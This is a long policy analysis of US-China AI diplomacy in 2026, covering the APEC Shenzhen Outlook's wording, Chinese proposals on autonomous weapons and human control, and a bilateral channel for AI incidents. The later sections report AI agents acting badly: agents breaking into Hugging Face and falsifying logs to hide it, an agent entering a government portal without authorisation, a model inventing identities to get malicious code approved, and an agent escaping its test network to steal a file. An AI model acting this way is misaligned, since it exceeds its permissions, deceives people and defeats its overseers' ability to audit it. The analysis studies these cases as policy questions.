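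According to *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), China had hoped for agreement by the evening of 17 November but did not get it. The delegation from Taiwan, which takes part in APEC as an economy, said that the dispute was mainly about concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term). It also warned against treating the dispute as simply one between the United States and China. A phrase with neither term would have let both sides avoid conceding, though no official account confirms that this was the reason.

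The dispute over names can't explain all the changes, because China could have kept "fair" and "non-discriminatory" whatever the technology was called. China can cite such words against American chip controls, as it can cite the UN resolution it led in 2024. On 16 November, the United States tightened those controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. American negotiators had an obvious reason to refuse the two words that week, although it is not known whether they did.

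The safety language became narrower as well as vaguer. "Secure and reliable development" would have covered unintended faults. The adopted phrase covers only deliberate misuse for malicious purposes, which the Outlook lists alongside data breaches and online scams. It does not cover the Hangzhou agent, because its laboratory meant no harm. The Outlook also supports "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches" without explaining what either requires.

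The second document has no passage on the risks of the technology, although China's first outline of it included a part on secure and reliable AI. The word "safety" appears once, in a promise to use technology to "enhance occupational safety and health". The Chinese version also uses *anquan* only there.

### Three versions of the result

The official Chinese version of the second document, in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), avoids "AI", as the English does. The two versions differ slightly elsewhere, mostly because the Chinese is closer to official usage. "High-quality full employment" (高质量充分就业), a fixed phrase in Chinese employment policy, appears twice in the Chinese version. The English has "high-quality and full employment" the first time but only "quality job creation" the second. Chinese readers therefore see a domestic policy goal in a text that 21 economies adopted,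 although the English version commits foreign governments to somewhat less.

The Outlook's clause on misuse is more puzzling because its wording differs between sources. United Daily News, relaying Xinhua, says it warns against malicious uses of "AI and other emerging technologies", and the Russian site Vesti.ru (2026) quotes the same wording in Russian. The English text, which matters most because APEC works in English, has "digital and emerging technologies". Either "AI" was removed only from the English version, or both reports drew on an earlier draft. In either case, "AI" was probably in the clause until late in the negotiations.

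Chinese official accounts were also inconsistent about the document's name. On 13 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson was still looking forward to a "Shenzhen Leaders' Declaration", according to Global Times' *China, other APEC economies reach nearly 50 economic, trade outcomes* (2026). A source told Reuters that the host decided to change "Declaration" to "Outlook". Xinhua's English notice of the adoption used "Outlook", but its Chinese report said the leaders had adopted a declaration. Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) also used "declaration", in English. The difference has no legal effect, but "declaration" makes the meeting sound more successful.

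Accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI were similarly generous. The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026) reports that Wang Yi called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, and lists AI governance among the summit's priorities. The Outlook's section on innovation does not contain the word "governance". The leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion on AI, as ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) points out. ABC Color had expected China to press for regulation.

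China's favourite phrases about control appeared in Shenzhen, but not in the passages on technology that governments adopted. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The business summit held alongside the leaders' meeting published an initiative to keep AI "controllable and reliable". TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses* presents the initiative as the position of the APEC economies, but business delegates can't commit governments.

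China may have accepted the loss of these words to get unanimity. Disagreements had left APEC without a joint communiqué in 2018, and a repeat in Shenzhen would have embarrassed the host. The outcome suggests that in November 2026 China cared more about a text that all 21 members supported than about one that named AI or its dangers.

### What a signature costs

Governments are commonly thought to sign vague texts on AI because doing so requires nothing of them. Singh (2026) takes this view of the Outlook in *Shenzhen APEC*, arguing that its language reflects the lowest common denominator and seems to conceal the dispute over AI. Much in the record supports this view. The New Delhi declaration, which contains almost no commitments, had by far the most supporters of the four summit texts. The Seoul statement, the most specific of the four, is the only one China did not sign. No government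 has had to change a law or stop a project because of any of these texts.

Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which was clear about the danger, while the United States and Britain refused the Paris statement even though it was vague. In Shenzhen, officials were still arguing over what to call the technology in the last days before the summit, so they probably thought the wording had consequences.

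This is probably because the texts are easy to comply with, but endorsing them can cause a government problems later. Other governments may quote an endorsed phrase in the next negotiation, and a government that changes its position has to explain why. China can use a text that mentions non-discrimination to argue against export controls. For the United States, the risk in a text that gives the UN a role is that others could later cite it to argue for a stronger one. Each side therefore checks how the other could use a text, and both readily accept safety phrases that they don't expect to be used against them.

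This explanation fits the cases where only one government signed better than a difference in concern about risk does. China did not sign the Seoul statement but described similar dangers in its own guidance within months. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but published an action plan in July that warned of AI's possible use in making weapons. These domestic documents show that China cared about AI escaping human oversight in 2024 and that the United States cared about safety in 2025, which could not be seen from their signatures alone.

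Even a text that a government accepted may not matter much to it later. The strongest warning about AI that both China and the United States have accepted came from Bletchley, but Xi left Bletchley out of his July 2026 list of China's contributions to AI governance.

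## Human control of weapons and military decisions

China has been more specific about human control of weapons than about human control of AI in general. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 members and restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In these talks, Chinese delegates have stated in writing which autonomous weapons they would ban and which they would allow.

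### What the terms permit

The main terms for human control differ in what a person has to do, and when.

| Term | What a person must do | Example of what it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve each attack in advance | A drone that finds a target and waits for permission |
| Human on the loop | Watch the system and stop it if necessary | A missile defence system that fires by itself while an operator watches |
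| Meaningful human control | Understand the system well enough, and have enough time and authority, to make a real decision about the use of force | A weapon with some autonomy, if people limit its targets, area and running time |
| Human involvement | Take part at some stage | A drone that a person launches and then leaves alone |

No treaty defines "meaningful human control". The researcher Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), describes it as people keeping sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly selecting and attacking targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that a key part of such control is that users understand how the system functions. By that standard, an officer who approves every strike without knowing how the software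 identified the target is in the loop but does not have meaningful control.

China's main paper on human control of weapons says that weapons should be "always under human control", the same phrase the civilian AI Safety Governance Framework uses for AI. The paper does not use the word "meaningful", although Mako writes that China wants weapons to remain under meaningful human control. Despite the strict-sounding "always", the phrase sets no standard for how well the person must understand the weapon or how much time they must have.

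### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The paper asked countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure people could suspend them at any time. According to the South China Morning Post, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, also opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty. He probably had the United States in mind.

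The following August, China proposed a more detailed scheme. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. *Lethality*: it carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. *Autonomy*: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
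3. *Impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. *Indiscriminate killing*: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. *Evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China would support a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics on its list. Its model for the ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it in war. Negotiators could add characteristics to the list, but each addition would make the ban narrower, because a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be covered.

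In 2018 China used the same five characteristics to define all lethal autonomous weapons. By 2022 it used them to define only the weapons to be banned, which left room for a second category of acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They must also be "secure, credible, reliable and manageable", which looks like a variant of Xi's formula "safe, reliable and controllable". Each country would choose its own measures to achieve this.

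The two categories in China's paper, acceptable and unacceptable, do not cover every weapon. A weapon that nobody can suspend is not acceptable, but if it reliably tells tanks from buses, it does not kill indiscriminately and so is not unacceptable either. The paper contains no rule for such a weapon.

### A drone that picks its own targets

Suppose a soldier launches an armed drone over a stretch of the front and sets it to destroy armoured vehicles. The drone searches the area, selects a vehicle and attacks it without further approval. The soldier can call the drone back until it strikes.

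| Chinese criterion | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes. It carries a warhead |
| Autonomy | No. It picks the target alone, but the soldier keeps some control throughout the flight |
| Impossibility of termination | No. The soldier can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, provided that it can recognise armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | No. Its software does not change in flight |

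The drone meets one of the five criteria for an "unacceptable" weapon, so it does not fall into that category. It would count as "acceptable" if it could reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

If the enemy then jams the radio link, the soldier can no longer recall the drone. The drone now meets the third criterion and arguably the second, but still not the fourth or fifth, so it belongs in neither category. Jamming is common in war, and armies want autonomous drones partly because they keep working when jammed.

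A rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid the drone even if its radio worked, because nobody approves the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also treat the drone more strictly than China would. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The drone fits this definition even with a recall button, because nobody intervenes in the choice of target. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It would therefore want the drone banned if it targeted soldiers and restricted if it targeted vehicles.

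*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", as well as those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The words "in practice" might cover even a drone that targets tanks, since tanks have crews.

Some Western governments would also allow the drone. In 2022 seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed to outlaw weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. A drone that its operator can recall is not completely outside human control. Unlike the Chinese proposal, the European one would ban a weapon that was outside all human control but still killed selectively.

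Mako argues that China's definition is so narrow that it excludes many weapons with substantial autonomy, including some that China is developing. Such weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in a crowded place. But Chinese delegates interviewed for the essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the definition narrow. They expected that rapid technical progress, especially in the United States, could soon produce weapons with no human oversight.

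The objection holds even if the delegates are right about the technology. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks with a weapon that kills regardless of its target, so China's proposed ban would add little to the rules on using such weapons, although it could stop armies from developing them. An army could avoid the ban by fitting its weapons with a recall button, which most commanders would want anyway. The requirements for acceptable weapons are stricter, but China would leave each government to police its own compliance.

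### When are the conditions "mature"?

China has avoided opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 statement to the United Nations, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on how to define the weapons and what the rules should cover.

China wants to hold these negotiations under the CCW. China's *Working paper* (2025) to the treaty's annual meeting calls the CCW's role "irreplaceable". CCW members decide by consensus, so any member, including China, can block a text. China has no veto in the General Assembly, where 156 countries backed a resolution in November 2025 that called for urgent work towards a binding instrument. According to Mako, China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. A similar resolution won 163 votes in October 2026.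 Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that five countries opposed it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

China's first condition is now close to being met. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons and requires control and human judgment in their use. Before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the characterisation depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he added that a system falls within the characterisation if it picks its own targets from a class that people have set. The characterisation would therefore cover the anti-tank drone, though the report does not ban it.

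Governments agreed more easily on the word "control" because they understood it differently. Turkey put on record that the text did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. A week later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. China welcomed the report in a few sentences and did not explain what it meant by "control".

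In November the review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Their opposition meant that China did not have to show whether it would accept a binding mandate. If the experts also settle what the rules should cover, it will be harder for Beijing to argue that conditions are not mature.

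### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023. These meetings cover all military uses, including intelligence and planning, and their texts are not binding.

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
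| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Seoul blueprint set out more detailed principles than the call from The Hague. China has not explained its change of position in any detail. Its position had changed in a similar way at the civilian AI summits, where it accepted the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the more specific Seoul ministerial statement. In A Coruña, the Chinese delegation presented its own concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

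China has also stayed out of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States presented at the summit in The Hague. The more than fifty countries that have endorsed it commit to testing their systems, training the people who use them, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China probably did not want to join rules that its main rival had written and was recruiting other countries to support. The contents alone do not explain its absence, because China also called for training and the ability to suspend a weapon in its 2022 paper.

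Chinese officials also use the language of human control to criticise the American armed forces. In March 2026 a journalist asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War wanted technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. Jiang replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). "Runaway" is probably a translation of *shikong*, or "loss of control".

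Jiang's statement is the broadest of the Chinese commitments, because it covers "all relevant weapon systems" and came from the ministry responsible for the armed forces. But he made it as a criticism of another country, and it gives no detail about Chinese weapons.

### Nuclear weapons: Lima, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments used closely matching words for the agreement in their published readouts. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV republished by 水母网, repeats the Chinese wording, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons").

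The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) manner. China had used the same English phrase in its 2022 working paper, so the United States may have accepted a Chinese term.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which includes the analysis a president would use to judge whether an attack is under way. A government could keep to the Lima wording while relying on AI for that analysis, including the interpretation of radar and satellite data.

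Even so, this is the best-supported understanding on military AI between the two countries. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each can believe the other's promise without inspecting its command systems. In May 2026, when the two countries announced a new AI dialogue, AFP noted in a report carried by The Standard that little further cooperation had followed the agreement.

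### Military operations: Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this understanding. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

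The first version would require a person to help decide which vehicle the anti-tank drone strikes, because that choice is a military decision by an AI system. The second version would not apply, because a strike on one vehicle is not a major operation. It would even allow an offensive with a thousand such drones, as long as an officer gave the order to begin.

The Chinese account is broader and does not mention the armed forces. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had used the same general formula in Washington in September. Taken literally, it includes weapons, but it is Xi's proposal, and the account does not mention Trump agreeing to it.

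| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, American account | Shenzhen, Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The launch of major military operations | AI in general |
| Where it appeared | Both governments' readouts | A television interview | Xinhua's report of what Xi said |
| Confirmation by the other side | Yes | None known | None known |

The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding. Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, he told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by 28 November neither government had explained what counts as "major" or how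 anyone would monitor compliance.

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version since then. Its silence is hard to explain as disagreement with the substance, because Jiang Bin had asked for more in March, when he said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Chinese officials may have wanted to avoid a specific promise that others could hold the army to, or Xi may have only repeated his general formula and Bessent gave it a military meaning. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, so the understanding is better evidence of what Washington wanted to announce than of what China accepted.

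### Speed, machine advice and verification

The strongest argument for the Shenzhen formula is that it rules out the most alarming case, an AI system starting a war without anyone's order. It also leaves an officer who can refuse and whom a court or a superior can hold responsible. These benefits are real, but few commanders in either country would want to give up the decision to start a war.

The formula offers less protection once fighting has begun. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If a system presents an officer with forty possible targets in two minutes, the officer has three seconds for each and can't check any of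 them properly, even though a human is involved in every strike.

The CCTV programme described a case in which reliance on machine advice nearly caused a serious incident. Citing a CNN report from September 2026, it said that American forces had prepared to stop and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. State television had an obvious motive for choosing an American mistake, but the case still shows a limit of Bessent's formula, which does not require the kind of second check that prevented the boarding. People were involved from the analysis to the planned boarding, so the operation would have satisfied the formula even if it had gone ahead.

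Verification is even harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell a drone that waits for human approval from one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Records of who approved a strike would help, but the government that carried out the strike would hold them. Mako notes that compliance with existing laws of war already depends mostly on each state reviewing its own weapons, and that China, like other major powers, reveals little about its reviews.

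Written confirmation from Beijing would make the understanding more useful even without inspections, because Washington could cite it after an incident and ask who had made the decision. The two governments could also agree on what the words mean in particular cases. Liao wants experts to work out scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war, and China's 2022 paper proposed case studies and scenario workshops. The first case could be the drone that loses its radio link, since it fits neither of China's categories and Bessent's second version would not restrict it.

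## The US-China talks of 2026: "super intelligence" and "AI incident"

China and the United States have held government talks on AI since May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, and each published an account of the agreement. The two accounts match almost word for word but use different names for the technology, and neither defines "AI incident".

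### From Geneva to Washington

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department, chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese account, lists five other Chinese bodies that took part, including the CAC, the science and industry ministries, and the state planning agency. Each side described the risks it saw and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round is known to have taken place before President Biden left office.

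Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Their officials described its purpose differently from the start. According to an AFP report in The Standard, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" that would keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. He was probably thinking of models such as Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had recently withheld from public release because hackers could exploit it. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of making AI serve "the progress of human civilisation". Relations were poor at the time. The White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent product.

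The first exchange came four months later, during a round of trade negotiations. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily names the two men as the leads, but Global Times' English report of the same briefing, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), does not.

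The dialogue was the first under that mechanism, but the Geneva talks had come earlier. Moving AI into the trade talks brought in higher-ranking negotiators with different expertise. He Lifeng is in charge of trade with the United States and Bessent runs the Treasury, and neither heads an agency that tests or regulates AI models. The Commerce Ministry did not mention the CAC, which had sent people to Geneva.

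Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump initially called fears of catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. By the end of the visit, however, both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

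### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. China's State Council published its English version the next day. The table shows both versions' clauses on AI as ChinaTechNews.com quotes them.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
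| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI incidents" |

These sentences are so similar that officials from the two governments almost certainly negotiated them together. The September agreement is therefore much better documented than the military understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen, which only the American side has described.

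The small differences between the American and Chinese texts have little practical effect. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while the State Council said the two sides had agreed to create it. A meeting in October would have met the terms of only the American text. In both versions, the governments promise only to exchange views.

The incident clause seems weaker than Bessent's original proposal. An alert system works only if someone sends alerts, but a government could leave a communication channel unused and still keep to the agreement. In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent again described a stronger arrangement. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The published clauses contain neither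 a duty to alert nor the word "serious".

### Trump's term and the researchers' term

In its fact sheet on the summit, the White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump invented this usage because he disliked the term "AI". In his administration's documents, "super intelligence" means all AI, including a chatbot that writes advertisements.

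Researchers use "superintelligence", normally written as one word, to mean a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Few researchers think such a machine exists yet.

Both meanings appear in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The article uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have. It then quotes an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who finds it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. It also quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban artificial superintelligence. She presumably means the term in Wang's sense, since in Trump's sense the ban would cover every AI product.

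The confusion would be worse in Chinese. The obvious translation of Trump's term, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is already the Chinese word for the researchers' concept of superintelligence. A Chinese official who had promised to report *chaoji zhineng* incidents could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report until someone built a superintelligent system. The ordinary Chinese word for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), avoids the problem and is the term in China's existing laws and plans.

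On 26 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the American wording. The spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The White House had described an agreement between two leaders, but the ministry presented it as a choice by one of them. This avoided contradicting Trump the day after a friendly visit, while China kept "AI" in its own text. The spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, so China can still adopt the term later.

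China used its own term and let the United States use a different one, which was not adoption, adaptation or contestation. This was possible because each side published a separate text. At the APEC summit in November, 21 economies had to agree on a single text, and their leaders wrote about "digital and emerging technologies" instead.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked his term. Xi may have said so in private, but he still uses "AI" in Xinhua's account of his remarks to Trump in Shenzhen, which Rediff quotes in English.

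### What is an "AI incident"?

The Chinese wording of the agreement does not narrow the term "incident". In Caixin's summary, the channel is for 人工智能相关事件 ("AI-related incidents"). The word *shijian* (事件) can mean almost any event, deliberate or not, while an accident would normally be *shigu* (事故). United Daily News describes the channel as one for 重大突發事件 ("major emergencies"). This resembles the language of China's Emergency Response Law, under which officials grade emergencies by severity. If Chinese negotiators think in those terms, a minor breach would not qualify.

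Three cases from the summer of 2026 show what a definition would have to cover. ChinaTechNews.com dates the first to June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The second was in July. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide the break-in. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

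China was not involved in any of the three. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which LaRoche, a researcher, asks what would happen if it were. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

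Cause is therefore the hardest part of the definition. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that there are two kinds of incident: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A victim can't tell which kind it faces in the first few hours. An operator of a Chinese power grid who found 700 American agents on its servers would have good reason to suspect the American government. The usual way to prove an accident is to share the logs, but in the Hugging Face case the agents had tampered with their logs. A definition limited to accidents would require officials to settle the cause before they called the other side, even if they were calling mainly to discuss it. It would be more practical to define an incident by what a system did and determine the cause later.

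Experts disagree about how serious an event should be to count as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such that an incident would have to injure people or do major economic damage. His example is an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and puts a hospital out of action. A Chinese proposal came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Its post, republished by the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, refers to loss-of-control and model-escape incidents (模型失控、逃逸事件). The table applies these three tests to five cases, two of them from earlier sections.

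| Case | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Loss of control or escape (Yuyuan Tantian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Australian portal | No, because it was in a third country | Doubtful | Probably |
| The Hangzhou agent leaves its test network and steals a file from another company | Yes, if the server was in China or the United States | No | Yes |
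| An AI system shuts down an American hospital by accident | Yes, if it broke into the hospital's network | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist makes a nerve agent with instructions from an open model | No | Yes, if he uses it | Only in the Chinese sense of *shikong*, which includes the spread of weapons knowledge |

Triolo's test would catch problems early, but it could require Washington to tell Beijing that one American company's agents had broken into another American company. Few governments would volunteer that. China would have had an interest in knowing, because Chinese developers distribute many of their models through Hugging Face. Chan's test would spare both governments such embarrassments, but it would delay a report until someone had been hurt or had lost a great deal of money. The case in the last row is the most awkward for negotiators, who could agree to report every "loss of control"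 and discover only after an attack that the Chinese side had expected a warning about the weapons recipe.

### Who has to tell whom

A government can report only what it knows. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule that required notification within three days of an attack would therefore have been impossible to follow. If the three days ran from when the laboratory identified its own agents, the rule would be easy to follow but would favour laboratories that investigate less thoroughly.

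Triolo argues that before the two countries can agree on a threshold for notifying each other of AI incidents, each needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to its government. California already has a reporting duty for large developers, but the United States has no general federal one. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, so it does not create one either. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who thinks California could move first and build trust while Washington takes longer. However, a state cannot commit the federal government to notifying China of incidents.

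The Chinese post is more demanding than either government's published text. According to the post, the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, what happens if someone fails to report, and how to grade risks. Yuyuan Tantian often signals official thinking on relations with the United States, and it cites people involved in the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. But the list is a journalist's summary of what might be discussed, so it would be a mistake to treat it as China's negotiating position.

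Whether "AI incident" needs a definition depends on what the channel is for. The press compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they agreed only that it was for use "in time of emergency", and left their leaders to decide what that meant. In a separate agreement in 1971, each side promised to tell the other at once about certain accidents with nuclear weapons. The AI channel could work like the hotline without a list of incidents, but it would need a definition to work like the 1971 agreement, because otherwise neither side could say that the other had broken its promise.

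Each side also needs someone to answer. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that one of the questions was "who sits at each end". In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. The American institute could provide this more easily than CnAISDA, which had no dedicated staff in late 2025. Sisson would quickly send the two leaders any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Bessent and He, who led the September exchange, fit neither role well. They have more authority than a technical office, but they could not judge by themselves whether a set of logs was genuine.

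"Who answers" can also mean who is responsible for the damage. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese hospital, Beijing might ask the American government to pay, or at least to punish the company. An official who expected such demands would hesitate to report anything. Aviation, where the term "incident" comes from, deals with this by separating safety investigations from questions of blame, and the AI channel could do the same. Neither of the September texts mentions responsibility.

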